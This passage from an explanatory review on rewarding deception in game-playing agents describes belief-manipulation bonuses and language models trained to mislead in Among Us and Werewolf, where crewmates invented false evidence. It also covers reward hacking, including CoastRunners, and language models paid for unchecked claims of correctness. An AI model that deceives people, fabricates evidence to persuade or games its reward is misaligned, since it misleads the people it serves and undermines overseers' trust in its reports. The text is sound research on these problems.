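- **Training time.** Sane and colleagues trained for 150 million steps in Rescue the General. If they counted steps as Aitchison and colleagues counted interactions, that is half as long, and the earlier benefit appeared only late in training.
- **Opponents.** Aitchison and colleagues tested each agent against opponents from all eight of their runs. Sane and colleagues tested agents against the opponents they had trained with. A blue team that has practised against a deceptive red soldier may have become better at catching one.
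- **The size of the bonus.** Both studies used a weight of 0.5 in Rescue the General, but the same weight can have a different effect if the programs scale the bonus differently.
- **Allies.** A spy in Avalon has a partner. Unless the partner already knows who the spy is, the bonus pays the spy for misleading the partner too.

### Learning what a belief is worth

The last of these problems comes from fixing in advance which way beliefs should move. Sane and colleagues' own method, *differentiable belief-based opponent shaping*, lets the agent learn the direction from the game. It tracks the observers' beliefs with the same Bayesian rule but adds no deception reward.

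Instead, a second network called the belief critic learns to predict the agent's future game reward from what the agent sees and what the observers probably believe. The program then calculates how a small change in the agent's policy would alter those beliefs *k* moves later, and adjusts the policy towards beliefs for which the critic predicts more reward. If lowering suspicion from 1% to 0.25% never helps the agent win, the critic learns to predict no extra reward for it. If a spy does better when its partner recognizes it, the spy can learn to give its partner a hint.

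In most of the experiments, the program used the agent's own view of the game as a stand-in for what observers think it can see. In Avalon the researchers also tried a version that predicts a separate view for each observer. The third game in the table is a coin-collecting game in which one agent is secretly either selfish or altruistic. The ranges are standard errors:

| Training | Wins in Rescue the General | Wins in Avalon | Score in the coin game |
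|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Belief bonus | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief critic, *k* = 1 | 18.5% ± 7.3 | 36.3% ± 11.0 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief critic, *k* = 3 | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 42.3% ± 8.8 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief critic, *k* = 5 | 6.6% ± 1.6 | 41.3% ± 3.9 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| Belief critic, *k* = 1, separate views | Not reported | 55.7% ± 4.8 | Not reported |
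| Belief critic, *k* = 3, separate views | Not reported | 50.7% ± 1.2 | Not reported |

The Avalon results with separate views are the only clear improvement. At *k* = 1, the three runs won 49%, 53% and 65% of games, and each beat every run trained on the game reward alone. But this version changed two things at once, so the gain could come from learning what beliefs are worth or from better guesses about what each observer sees. Giving the belief bonus the same guesses would help separate the two, but Sane and colleagues don't report such a test. They also say they don't know how well their agents would do against opponents the agents hadn't trained with.

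In Rescue the General, looking further ahead seemed to help up to three moves, but the win rate collapsed at five. Sane and colleagues had reason to expect trouble at long horizons, because each guess about an observer adds to the error in the next. They prove that after *k* moves the estimated belief can be off by as much as 2*k*ε, where ε is the largest error in the logarithm of a move's probability. This error is the distance between the estimated and actual beliefs, summed over all the roles, and is never more than 2. With ε = 0.1, the possible error grows from 0.2 after one move to 1 after five.

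This is a worst case, so it doesn't prove that accumulated errors caused the collapse. That explanation is consistent with the collapse happening in the game where agents see the world as images, which makes an observer's view hardest to guess. No similar collapse occurred in Avalon, where most of the information is public. The apparent improvement from one move to three could easily be noise, because its standard error is several times larger than the improvement. The results also depend on when the agents were tested, because every red agent eventually declined as the blue team learned to win. The agent with *k* = 1 declined later than those trained on the game reward or the belief bonus.

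### Hiding intentions without modelling the observer

An older method avoids guessing about observers altogether. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which of two goals carries a reward, and Bob has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without ever meeting Bob, to maximize

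average reward + β × I(A; G | S).

The last term is the *mutual information* between her action A and the goal G in a given state S, which measures how much her action reveals about the goal. The program compares Alice's policy for the actual goal with her average policy over both goals. Suppose she steps left 90% of the time when the goal is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right, and otherwise steps right. Her average policy is then 50% left, and the term is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If she walks straight up whatever the goal is, the term is zero. She learns to advertise the goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative.

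The ratios inside those logarithms are Bayes factors like ρ, with the original odds of each goal in place of an observer's current belief. With a negative β, Strouse and colleagues' term is therefore much like an average of the belief bonus. Both methods add their term to the rewards the agent learns from, which lets it plan for later deception, although Aitchison and colleagues present this as a difference between them. The more important difference is that Alice hides from an imaginary observer who sees everything she does, so she can't take advantage of the gaps in a real observer's view, and the best she can do is reveal nothing.

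In a 5-by-5 grid with the two goals in the top corners, Alice learned to walk straight up and turn only when she had to. This took her no extra time, and Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than he did when Alice signalled it. Without the extra term, Alice's behaviour was a random mixture of the two styles.

In a second game, Alice had to take a detour to hide her goal. She and Bob each needed a key that fitted the right door, and Bob had the shorter route. The detour took Alice past a master key that opened both doors, which left Bob unsure which door was right. When she trained without the term, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied her nearly every time. With β = −0.25, she took it from about half of her starting positions, and Bob beat or tied her much less than half the time. Alice trained alone, where the detour only lowered her game reward, so she would not have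 learned it from that reward. She might have if she had trained against Bob, since the detour helped her win.

Other researchers reward an agent for making an observer believe it is pursuing a specific false goal. *AI Deception* describes a family of methods called deceptive reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends partly on the goal an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. The agent often gives up some real reward early to make the false goal convincing. This is deception in the full sense, whereas Alice only keeps Bob uncertain.

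### Paying speakers to move others towards the truth

A designer can also reverse the belief bonus and reward an agent for making others better informed. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone discusses it in English and votes on whom to throw out.

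Because language models play the crewmates, the program can measure their beliefs directly. Between messages, it asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for and reads off the probability they give to the real imposter. These questions don't affect the game. A crewmate who has just spoken earns

reward for the message = B after the message − B before it,

where B is the sum of those probabilities. If three crewmates gave the imposter 20%, 30% and 40% before the message and 50%, 40% and 60% after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 points. When the researchers train imposters, they reverse the sign, so an imposter earns a belief bonus for drawing suspicion away from itself.

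Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as crewmates trained on the game's rewards alone. Most of that gain came from a separate part of the training, which taught crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard. The reward for speaking added relatively little. Crewmates who had learned to identify the imposter already tended to share their suspicions without being rewarded for it.

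Crewmates rewarded for moving others towards the truth often invented evidence against the real imposter because it persuaded the others. This follows from the formula, which rewards the belief a message produces, whether or not the message is true. A designer who wants honest speakers would also need to check whether their statements are true.

The imposters learned to accuse crewmates and copy the way they talk, and this sometimes worked. Untrained imposters did the same to a lesser extent, and Sarkar and colleagues didn't train imposters without the belief bonus, so it is unclear how much of the deception came from the bonus and how much from the reward for winning. After several rounds in which each side trained against the other, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games, so the bonus didn't give imposters a decisive advantage.

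Talking players also pose a risk that soldiers on a grid do not, because a language model that learns to persuade in English could use that skill outside the game. Starace and colleagues put Bayesian belief manipulation in their lowest risk class, partly because it needs a closed game with a fixed set of moves and beliefs that a program can observe.

### Paying for votes instead of beliefs

A program can read other players' beliefs only with access to their networks, but it can always see how they vote. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used votes as the evidence that a message had worked. This makes their reward closer to a success bonus than a belief bonus.

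Zhang and colleagues first tried rewarding language models only for winning, in six games with secret roles or hidden information. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training and then fell back to about 0.38. They attribute this to the loose connection between a single message and the final result, since a player can argue well and still lose because of someone else's mistake.

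They then trained five models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins with the werewolf's team. Each model chose an innocent player to accuse and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. All five got better at this, but by very different amounts. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48% with DeepSeek-7B and by only 4% with Qwen3-4B.

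The experiment shows that models can learn to misdirect a vote when they are rewarded for exactly that. It doesn't show that rewarding votes works better than rewarding wins, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train the same Minion on wins alone. In their earlier win-only test in this game, the model played every role in turn.

A player's influence can also hurt its own side. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues told models on the villagers' side of Werewolf to plan how to sway the other players. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, the rate rose to 34%. A player who is persuasive but mistaken gets the wrong people voted out, so Zhang and colleagues warn against rewarding influence by itself.

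The Minion doesn't face that problem, since it knows who the werewolf is. But the other players in its games were fixed models that never learned from being fooled. In Kuhn poker, an adaptive opponent responds to extra bluffing by calling more often. Players who kept losing to the Minion might likewise learn to distrust whoever is quickest to accuse.

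## Extra rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

A designer may want a bonus that helps an agent discover bluffing without changing how much bluffing is best. A theorem from 1999 describes the only kind of extra reward that is guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged in every environment. Attempt bonuses and success bonuses are not of this kind. The belief bonus comes close, but mainly lacks a deduction at the end of the game that takes back what it added.

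### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Researchers call extra rewards that guide an agent *shaping rewards*, and some early ones failed. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with an agent that moves along a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal.

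Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. The designer gives every state a score Φ, known as its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in the score:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The best policies are then the same with or without the extra reward, whatever scores the designer picks. If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses an extra 3 points. The round trip still loses 2 points, as it did without the extra reward.

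The discounted extra rewards over a game of N moves are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. The agent can't influence the first, Φ(s₀), because it hasn't moved yet. In a task that never ends, the last term, which is multiplied by γᴺ, shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra rewards then change every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

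Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can lead to worse policies in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of this kind is therefore not guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged, though it may still be harmless in a particular game.

### Settling up at the end

In games that end, such as card games, the discounted potential of the final state, γᴺΦ(s_N), can change which strategy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 points and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the first is worth 1,000γ to the agent and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending that earns nothing whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

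The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the game ends, even if it ends only because time runs out. On the last move, the agent then loses all the potential it has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in games that continue beyond it.

### Games with several players

When the opponents' strategies are fixed, shaping changes the return of each of a player's strategies by the same amount, so the player's best responses stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) use this argument in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* to prove that the game's equilibria don't change, however many players receive the extra reward. A designer can therefore give the extra reward only to the bluffer. The condition on final states still applies, and Grześ shows that a large potential on a bad final state can create a new equilibrium.

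Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which two agents could take a safe 9 points or try to coordinate, which earned 10 points if they succeeded and lost 10 if they failed. Unshaped agents learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100%. One that favoured failed coordination lowered it to zero, but those agents still took the safe 9 points. When agents instead received rewards for entering certain states, without the matching deductions, they learned to fail and lose 10. Which equilibrium the agents find matters less in two-player poker, where all equilibria have the same value, than in games with more players, where it can matter a lot.

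The proof covers games where every player sees everything. Devlin and Kudenko expect the result to hold for games with hidden information if the potential depends on what the agent observes. The potential can probably depend on secret cards as well, because the terms cancel within each game and leave only the starting potential, which the deal determines.

### Why a bonus for successful bluffs fails

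The application to deception rewards that follows is a derivation from these theorems, not a published result.

Without discounting, a potential-based reward adds up to zero over any series of moves that returns to the same state. A bonus for each successful lie can't be potential-based, because it can add up to more than zero over such a loop. In Cheat, the cards can return to where they were after some successful lies and some failed ones, but the player keeps the bonuses and can earn more on the next loop.

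Kuhn poker has no loops, but the bonus fails there too. A bluff that makes the opponent fold ends the hand, so the bonus amounts to giving that final state a positive potential. Setting that potential to zero would cancel the bonus as soon as the agent earned it. A bonus for attempting a bluff could last a move or two before the agent had to lose it again.

### The belief bonus as a change in potential

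The belief bonus of Aitchison and colleagues is −log ρ, where ρ is the factor by which a move multiplies the observer's belief in the agent's true role. If the estimates are exact, ρ is the new belief divided by the old one, so

bonus = log(old belief) − log(new belief).

This is the change in a potential equal to minus the logarithm of the belief, provided γ = 1. Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure of the agent's true role. Two misleading moves each halve that belief, and then the agent gives itself away enough to restore it:

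| Change in belief | ρ | Bonus | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 to 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | 4 | −1.386 | 0 |

When the observer recovers from being misled, the agent loses all the extra reward it earned by misleading them. Only the observer's first and last beliefs affect the total extra reward, so the agent can't gain by misleading the observer, letting them recover and misleading them again.

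The bonus still changes the best strategy if the game ends before the reversal. An agent that finishes with the belief at 0.125 keeps its 1.386 points. If a win is worth 10 points, a loss is worth −10 points and the bonus counts in full, the agent would accept a win rate almost 7 percentage points lower to finish with the belief at 0.125 instead of 0.5. The bonus can also penalize a winning move. A red soldier who shoots the general in plain view might raise a blue soldier's belief from 0.125 to 1, which brings a 2.08-point penalty.

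To make the bonus neutral, the program must subtract log(first belief ÷ last belief) for each observer when the game ends. In the example, this subtracts 1.386 from the agent's reward if the belief stayed at 0.125, and adds 0.693 if the winning shot raised the belief to 1. The total bonus is then zero in every game, and only the timing of the rewards differs. Aitchison and colleagues do not describe such a correction.

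### Discounting, clipping and bad estimates

Their agents also used a discount factor of 0.99, so gains and later losses during the game don't fully cancel. Suppose the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and recovers 100 moves later. The agent gains 0.693 at once, but the later loss counts for only 0.693 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.25. The agent is left with a net gain of about 0.44 and can repeat the cycle.

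The correct formula, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), removes the gain by deducting a fraction of the potential on each move. If the potential is measured from the starting belief, it is 0.693 while the belief stays at 0.25. The agent then loses 1% of that, or about 0.007 points, on each move, and these deductions exactly cancel the gain.

The limits of −20 and 20 on each raw bonus can also prevent gains and losses from cancelling out. If a belief fell in two steps worth 15 points each and recovered in a single step worth −30, the agent would gain 30 points and lose only 20. This should be rare, since a bonus of 20 requires a move that divides the belief by about 485 million, but a network that predicts probabilities very close to zero could produce a change that large.

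Next, the program rescales the bonuses so that their returns have a variance of one. Dividing every bonus by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, because it only rescales the potential. But if the divisor changes during a game, a bonus and the later deduction that should cancel it may be divided by different numbers, so they no longer cancel.

Leaving out dead players and most observers who can't see the agent can also change the best strategy. An agent could mislead a soldier, then shoot them and avoid any penalty for evidence that comes out later. A neutral version would have to cancel the net reward from that soldier at death. With a living soldier, the program may count a fall in belief in full but miss the recovery.

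Estimation error is probably the most serious problem. The program predicts the observers' beliefs with one part of a network and the action probabilities with another, and nothing forces the next belief estimate to equal the last one multiplied by ρ. If the belief estimate stays at 0.5, an agent can repeat a move with a ρ of 0.5 and earn a reward of 0.693 every time.

A designer can prevent this by calculating the bonus directly from two successive belief estimates. Each estimate is then added once and subtracted once, so the total cancels even if the estimates are wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes the general point that the potential doesn't need to be correct. A bad estimate gives the agent poor guidance but doesn't change its best strategy.

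The estimates will also change as the network learns. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change over time, explains that the program must use the first state's potential from when the agent left it and the next state's potential from when the agent reached it. If a program stores old moves and later updates only one of the two values, the terms no longer cancel.

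### What a neutral bonus can do

A bonus that leaves the best strategy unchanged can lead an agent to try bluffing sooner, but it can't make it worthwhile to bluff more often. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The agent starts with optimistic estimates for some moves and corrects them through experience.

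In Kuhn poker this head start wouldn't last long. Suppose the first player gains 1 point of potential by betting a Jack and loses it when the hand ends. This wouldn't affect an agent that learns from the total result of each hand, but an agent that learns move by move would overrate the bluff at first and try it more often, until it learned that the extra point always disappears. The bonus couldn't keep the agent bluffing through a period when bluffs lose chips, such as when it bets Jacks but not yet Kings.

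A belief potential is more useful for teaching a long feint. An untrained agent that makes each of five necessary moves one time in ten will almost never complete the feint by chance. If each move lowers an observer's belief in the truth, the potential rewards each move separately, and the agent needs only about ten attempts to find each one. It can therefore learn the start of the feint before it has ever completed the whole sequence.

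Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best play, which would make learning easy. A potential based on opponents' beliefs is a good substitute only where misled opponents usually lose. The belief critic of Sane and colleagues, which predicts future game reward partly from observers' beliefs, might therefore make a better potential than the beliefs themselves.

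A neutral bonus also avoids the side effects that even a tiny success bonus has in Kuhn poker. Whatever its size, it leaves all the equilibria and the second player's calling rate unchanged. A designer who wants an agent to bluff more than is optimal under the game's own rewards therefore needs a different method.

The theorem covers the best strategies, not what a neural network will learn in practice. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to a potential. In theory this should make no difference, but it measurably changed how well shaping worked.

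### Repaying or correcting other bonuses

Several recent methods try to keep other bonuses from changing the best strategy. Researchers designed them mainly for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives the agent these bonuses during a game and subtracts them all at the end. This prevented agents from settling on bad policies in small grid games. In principle, a designer could do the same with bonuses for unchallenged lies in Cheat.

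With discounting, the final deduction needed to cancel earlier bonuses can become enormous. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus earned 500 moves before the end requires a deduction of about 152 points. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very hard to find. Agents whose curiosity bonuses were cancelled at the end never scored. The belief potential avoids such a large final deduction because it adjusts for discounting on every move.

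The ADOPS method corrects the bonus during play. It keeps separate estimates of future game reward and future bonuses. If a move looks worse than the agent's usual play on game reward alone, but the bonus would make it attractive, ADOPS cuts the bonus just enough to prevent this. If a move looks at least as good on game reward, but the bonus would put the agent off, ADOPS raises the bonus. The best version, which phased in the correction during training, outscored the uncorrected curiosity bonus (p = 0.038).

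ADOPS may not suit poker as well. At equilibrium, bluffing with a Jack earns the same as checking it, so whether the program cut or raised the bonus would depend on small errors in the estimates. Preserving the set of best moves also doesn't determine how often the agent should choose each one. The proof covers a single agent, whereas in self-play the value of a bluff changes as the opponent learns.

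### Fading the bonus out

A simpler fix is to reduce the bonus to zero before training ends, so that the agent finishes training on the game reward alone. Aitchison and colleagues phased in their bonus but never removed it. In Kuhn poker, phasing out the bonus would gradually undo the damage to the second player's strategy. As a success bonus falls from 1 chip to 0.1, the equilibrium calling rate with the Queen drops from 50% to about 35%, and at zero it returns to one third. The agents would still need time to adjust after the bonus reached zero.

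Forbes and colleagues faded out the curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, reducing it to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good early on, but they fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep finding points. A useful bluff might survive fading better, because the game reward reinforces it once the agent has learned it.

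Fading out the bonus can therefore test whether the extra bluffing was useful. If an agent stops bluffing when the bonus disappears and its winnings stay the same, the extra bluffing probably didn't help it win. If its winnings also fall, the agent may have lost a useful skill, and the designer could try fading the bonus more slowly.

### Finding out whether the bonus did harm

Aitchison and colleagues kept separate estimates for the game reward and the bonus. This doesn't by itself keep the best strategy unchanged, because their program adds the two to determine which moves to encourage. But separate estimates help the designer diagnose the agent's behavior. If they show that bluffing with a Jack loses 0.1 chips compared with checking and gains 0.25 in bonuses, the designer knows the agent is bluffing for the bonus.

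The final test should leave out the bonus and count chips, not bluffs or hands won. It should also include opponents from other training runs, since an agent may have learned to fool only its own training partners. Even a varied group may miss a weakness that a determined opponent would find, so the designer should measure exploitability too. In large games, where calculating it exactly is impractical, a designer can train new agents to beat the finished one, as Dewey and colleagues did with Solly. The tests should cover every seat, because a success bonus in Kuhn poker may harm only the second player's strategy.

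In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks that can reveal some faults in a reward function before training starts. They judged that 13 of 19 published driving studies used shaping rewards, such as penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages a car from changing lanes even to move away from an erratic driver. They advise defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately, reporting the agent's results on both, and either using a shaping method with a known guarantee or not shaping at all.

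Knox and colleagues also recommend checking whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would. Suppose a poker agent's score is its net chips plus 2 points per labelled bluff. Winning 10 chips without bluffing scores 10 points, while losing 1 chip with six bluffs scores 11. Anyone who wants the agent to win would prefer the first outcome. They also warn against counting the same outcome twice. A bonus for successful bluffs does this, because the agent already wins the pot when the opponent folds.

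They are also wary of adjusting a reward by trial and error until the agent performs better, but accept this for a shaping reward that the designer has defined separately. By that standard, the students who tried several bluff bonuses in Texas Hold'em could reasonably tune the size of the bonus if they compared sizes by chips won rather than hands won.

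## The bluff bonus as a proxy for winning

Strong poker players bluff, so a designer might reward an agent for bluffing in the hope of making it a strong player. Bluffing is then a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the real goal, winning. Proxies make most sense when the real goal is hard to measure. Poker winnings are easy to measure in chips, so the main reason to add a bluff bonus is that it might help the agent learn.

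The argument's premise is roughly true because most strong players bluff, though the first player in Kuhn poker can play perfectly without bluffing. But the conclusion doesn't follow, for four reasons.

### Four faults in the argument

One mistake is to treat a correlation as a cause. Suppose beginners in the second seat of Kuhn poker never bluff and fold a fifth of their Kings when facing a bet, while experts bluff with a third of their Jacks after a check and never fold a King. Both play against a first player who follows the equilibrium strategy that bets every King and a third of the Jacks.

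The experts win 1/18 of a chip per hand. The beginners hold a King and face a bet in one hand out of 18, and each fold costs them 3 chips, because they lose 1 instead of winning 2. They fold in a fifth of these hands, which costs them an average of 1/30 of a chip per hand played, so they win only 1/45. In the game records, players who bluff more would win more. But a beginner who learned to bluff as often as an expert would still win 1/45, because bluffing a Jack against this opponent earns the same as checking it. A beginner who learned to call with every King would win 1/18, the same as the experts.

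A bluff bonus also rewards a means of winning as if it were an end. In Kuhn poker, the first player's bluff with a Jack gains an average of (1 − 3c)/2 chips compared with a check, where c is how often the opponent calls with the Queen. The bluff gains half a chip if the opponent never calls with the Queen and loses a whole chip if the opponent always does. A bonus for attempting the bluff adds the same amount in both cases. To reflect how useful the bluff is, the bonus would have to equal (1 − 3c)/2, which the agent already receives in chips.

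A third problem is that the bluff detector may measure something other than bluffing. For example, the Leduc threshold rule counts sensible raises with a nine as bluffs. A perfect detector would fix this problem but not the others, and the beginner described above would still fold Kings.

Finally, a measure can be accurate until someone rewards it. This is Goodhart's law, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) traces to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. Among agents trained only to win chips, a large number of successful bluffs might well indicate good judgement about when opponents will fold. But an agent rewarded for each successful bluff can increase its count by attacking small pots that nobody bothers to defend, so the count is no longer a good indicator of judgement.

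### When a reward is hackable

*Reward hacking* means that an agent scores well on a proxy and badly on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no improvement in the robot's score can make the owner worse off. If it covers only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the second robot's work.

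A reward of chips won and a reward of chips won plus a bonus for each attempted bluff are a hackable pair. If an opponent calls with the Queen 40% of the time, bluffing with the Jack loses 0.1 chips more on average than checking. With an attempt bonus of 0.25, always bluffing scores 0.15 higher per Jack than never bluffing, even though it wins fewer chips.

Lowering the bonus to 0.05 makes never bluffing the best policy again, but the reward with the bonus still ranks some other policies differently from the reward without it. For example, an agent that always bluffs loses 0.10 chips per Jack, while one that never bluffs but mistakenly bets 42% of its Queens loses 0.07 chips per Queen if the opponent otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. Jacks and Queens are equally common, so the bluffer is the worse player. The bonus cuts its loss to 0.05 per Jack and ranks it above the other agent.

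Examples like this always exist. Skalse and colleagues prove that if agents may randomize freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because an agent's average return is a weighted sum of how often it makes each move in each situation. If two rewards weight the moves differently, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, though those policies may involve odd probabilities like the 42% above. The result holds even among policies that score close to the best possible, so using a good learning algorithm doesn't avoid the problem.

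The theorem covers a single agent in a fixed environment, which in poker means an opponent whose strategy never changes. Against such an opponent, an attempt bonus of any size is hackable. A success bonus is also hackable unless the opponent always calls with the Queen, in which case the agent never receives the bonus and it has no effect. The belief bonus is hackable because an agent can give up some wins to leave its opponents misled at the end. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

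Useful unhackable proxies exist if agents can't randomize. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, a true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not useless and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. This is little help in poker, where a player who must bluff a third of the time when holding a Jack has to randomize.

They also say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement between two policies, even policies that no training run would produce. A hackable reward may therefore do no harm, and the definition can't be used to estimate how likely harm is.

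### A boat that went in circles

In the best-known case of reward hacking, researchers in 2016 trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains, most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal. Instead, the agent learned to go in circles and hit the same green blocks over and over (DeepMind, 2020).

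A boat that follows the course presumably hits many targets along the way, so the score may have been a fair measure of progress before an agent began maximizing it. Similarly, players of Cheat make many false claims on the way to winning, but an agent that gets a bonus for each lie can get more reward by never finishing the game.

Unlike a bluff bonus, the points for green blocks in the boat race came from the game itself, so they count here as game reward, although DeepMind calls them a shaping reward. Leaving out every deception reward would therefore not have helped. Training on the game reward alone is safe only if the game scores what the designer wants. That is true of poker when the designer wants the agent to win chips, but it was not true of CoastRunners, where the designers wanted the agent to race.

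### Judging a bonus by its results

A defender of the bluff bonus can reply that every reward an agent can learn from is partly a proxy, so being a proxy is no objection to the bonus. Chips won in self-play, for example, stand in for chips won against people, and the negotiating agents of Lewis and colleagues showed that results against a practice partner can differ widely from results against people. The designer should train one agent with the bonus and one without it, and keep whichever wins more.

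*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the way people already behave. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In a traffic example, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes, but a policy that maximized average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

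By this standard, some bluff bonuses don't lead to reward hacking. Suppose the base policy is an equilibrium strategy for the first player in Kuhn poker, which loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. With a success bonus of 1 chip and an opponent who adapts, the agent still loses 1/18, so it isn't hacking the reward. An attempt bonus of 1.1 chips increases the loss to 5/18, which counts as reward hacking.

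The choice of base policy matters a lot, because almost any bonus that gets an agent playing could look good compared with an agent that has learned to fold every hand, as the first Lerpa agent did. The choice of opponents also matters, because the same success bonus harms the second player's strategy in a way that shows up only against opponents who get no bonus.

Test results should decide whether a bluff bonus is worth using, but that doesn't give a designer any reason to expect good results in advance. Relying on results also works only if the test measures the real goal. The students who tested bluff bonuses in Texas Hold'em compared hands won, which is another proxy for that goal.

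One good test may not be enough either. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. A designer should therefore keep counting chips throughout training. Skalse and colleagues take a position close to the defender's on rewards that a program learns from data. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before relying on it.

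### Paying a language model for claims that nobody checks

Developers of language models can reward bluffs unintentionally. Tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, so if developers reward a model for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bugs, they also reward that answer on every buggy program that the tests miss.

Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov studied this problem in *Honesty Is a Race*, whose basic rule is that honesty survives training when pr > b. Here b is the sure payment for an unchecked claim, and r is the payment for an honest attempt that succeeds, which happens with probability p. They tested the rule in three settings:

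- In logic puzzles, the model can claim without proof that a statement follows from some facts and rules, or it can show that the statement doesn't follow.
- In programming, it can call a program correct, or call it buggy and give an input on which it fails.
- In school mathematics, it can say "I don't know" for a sure payment or attempt an answer.

In the first two settings, the researchers deliberately rewarded unchecked claims, even where a full check was possible, to imitate cases where a full check is impossible.

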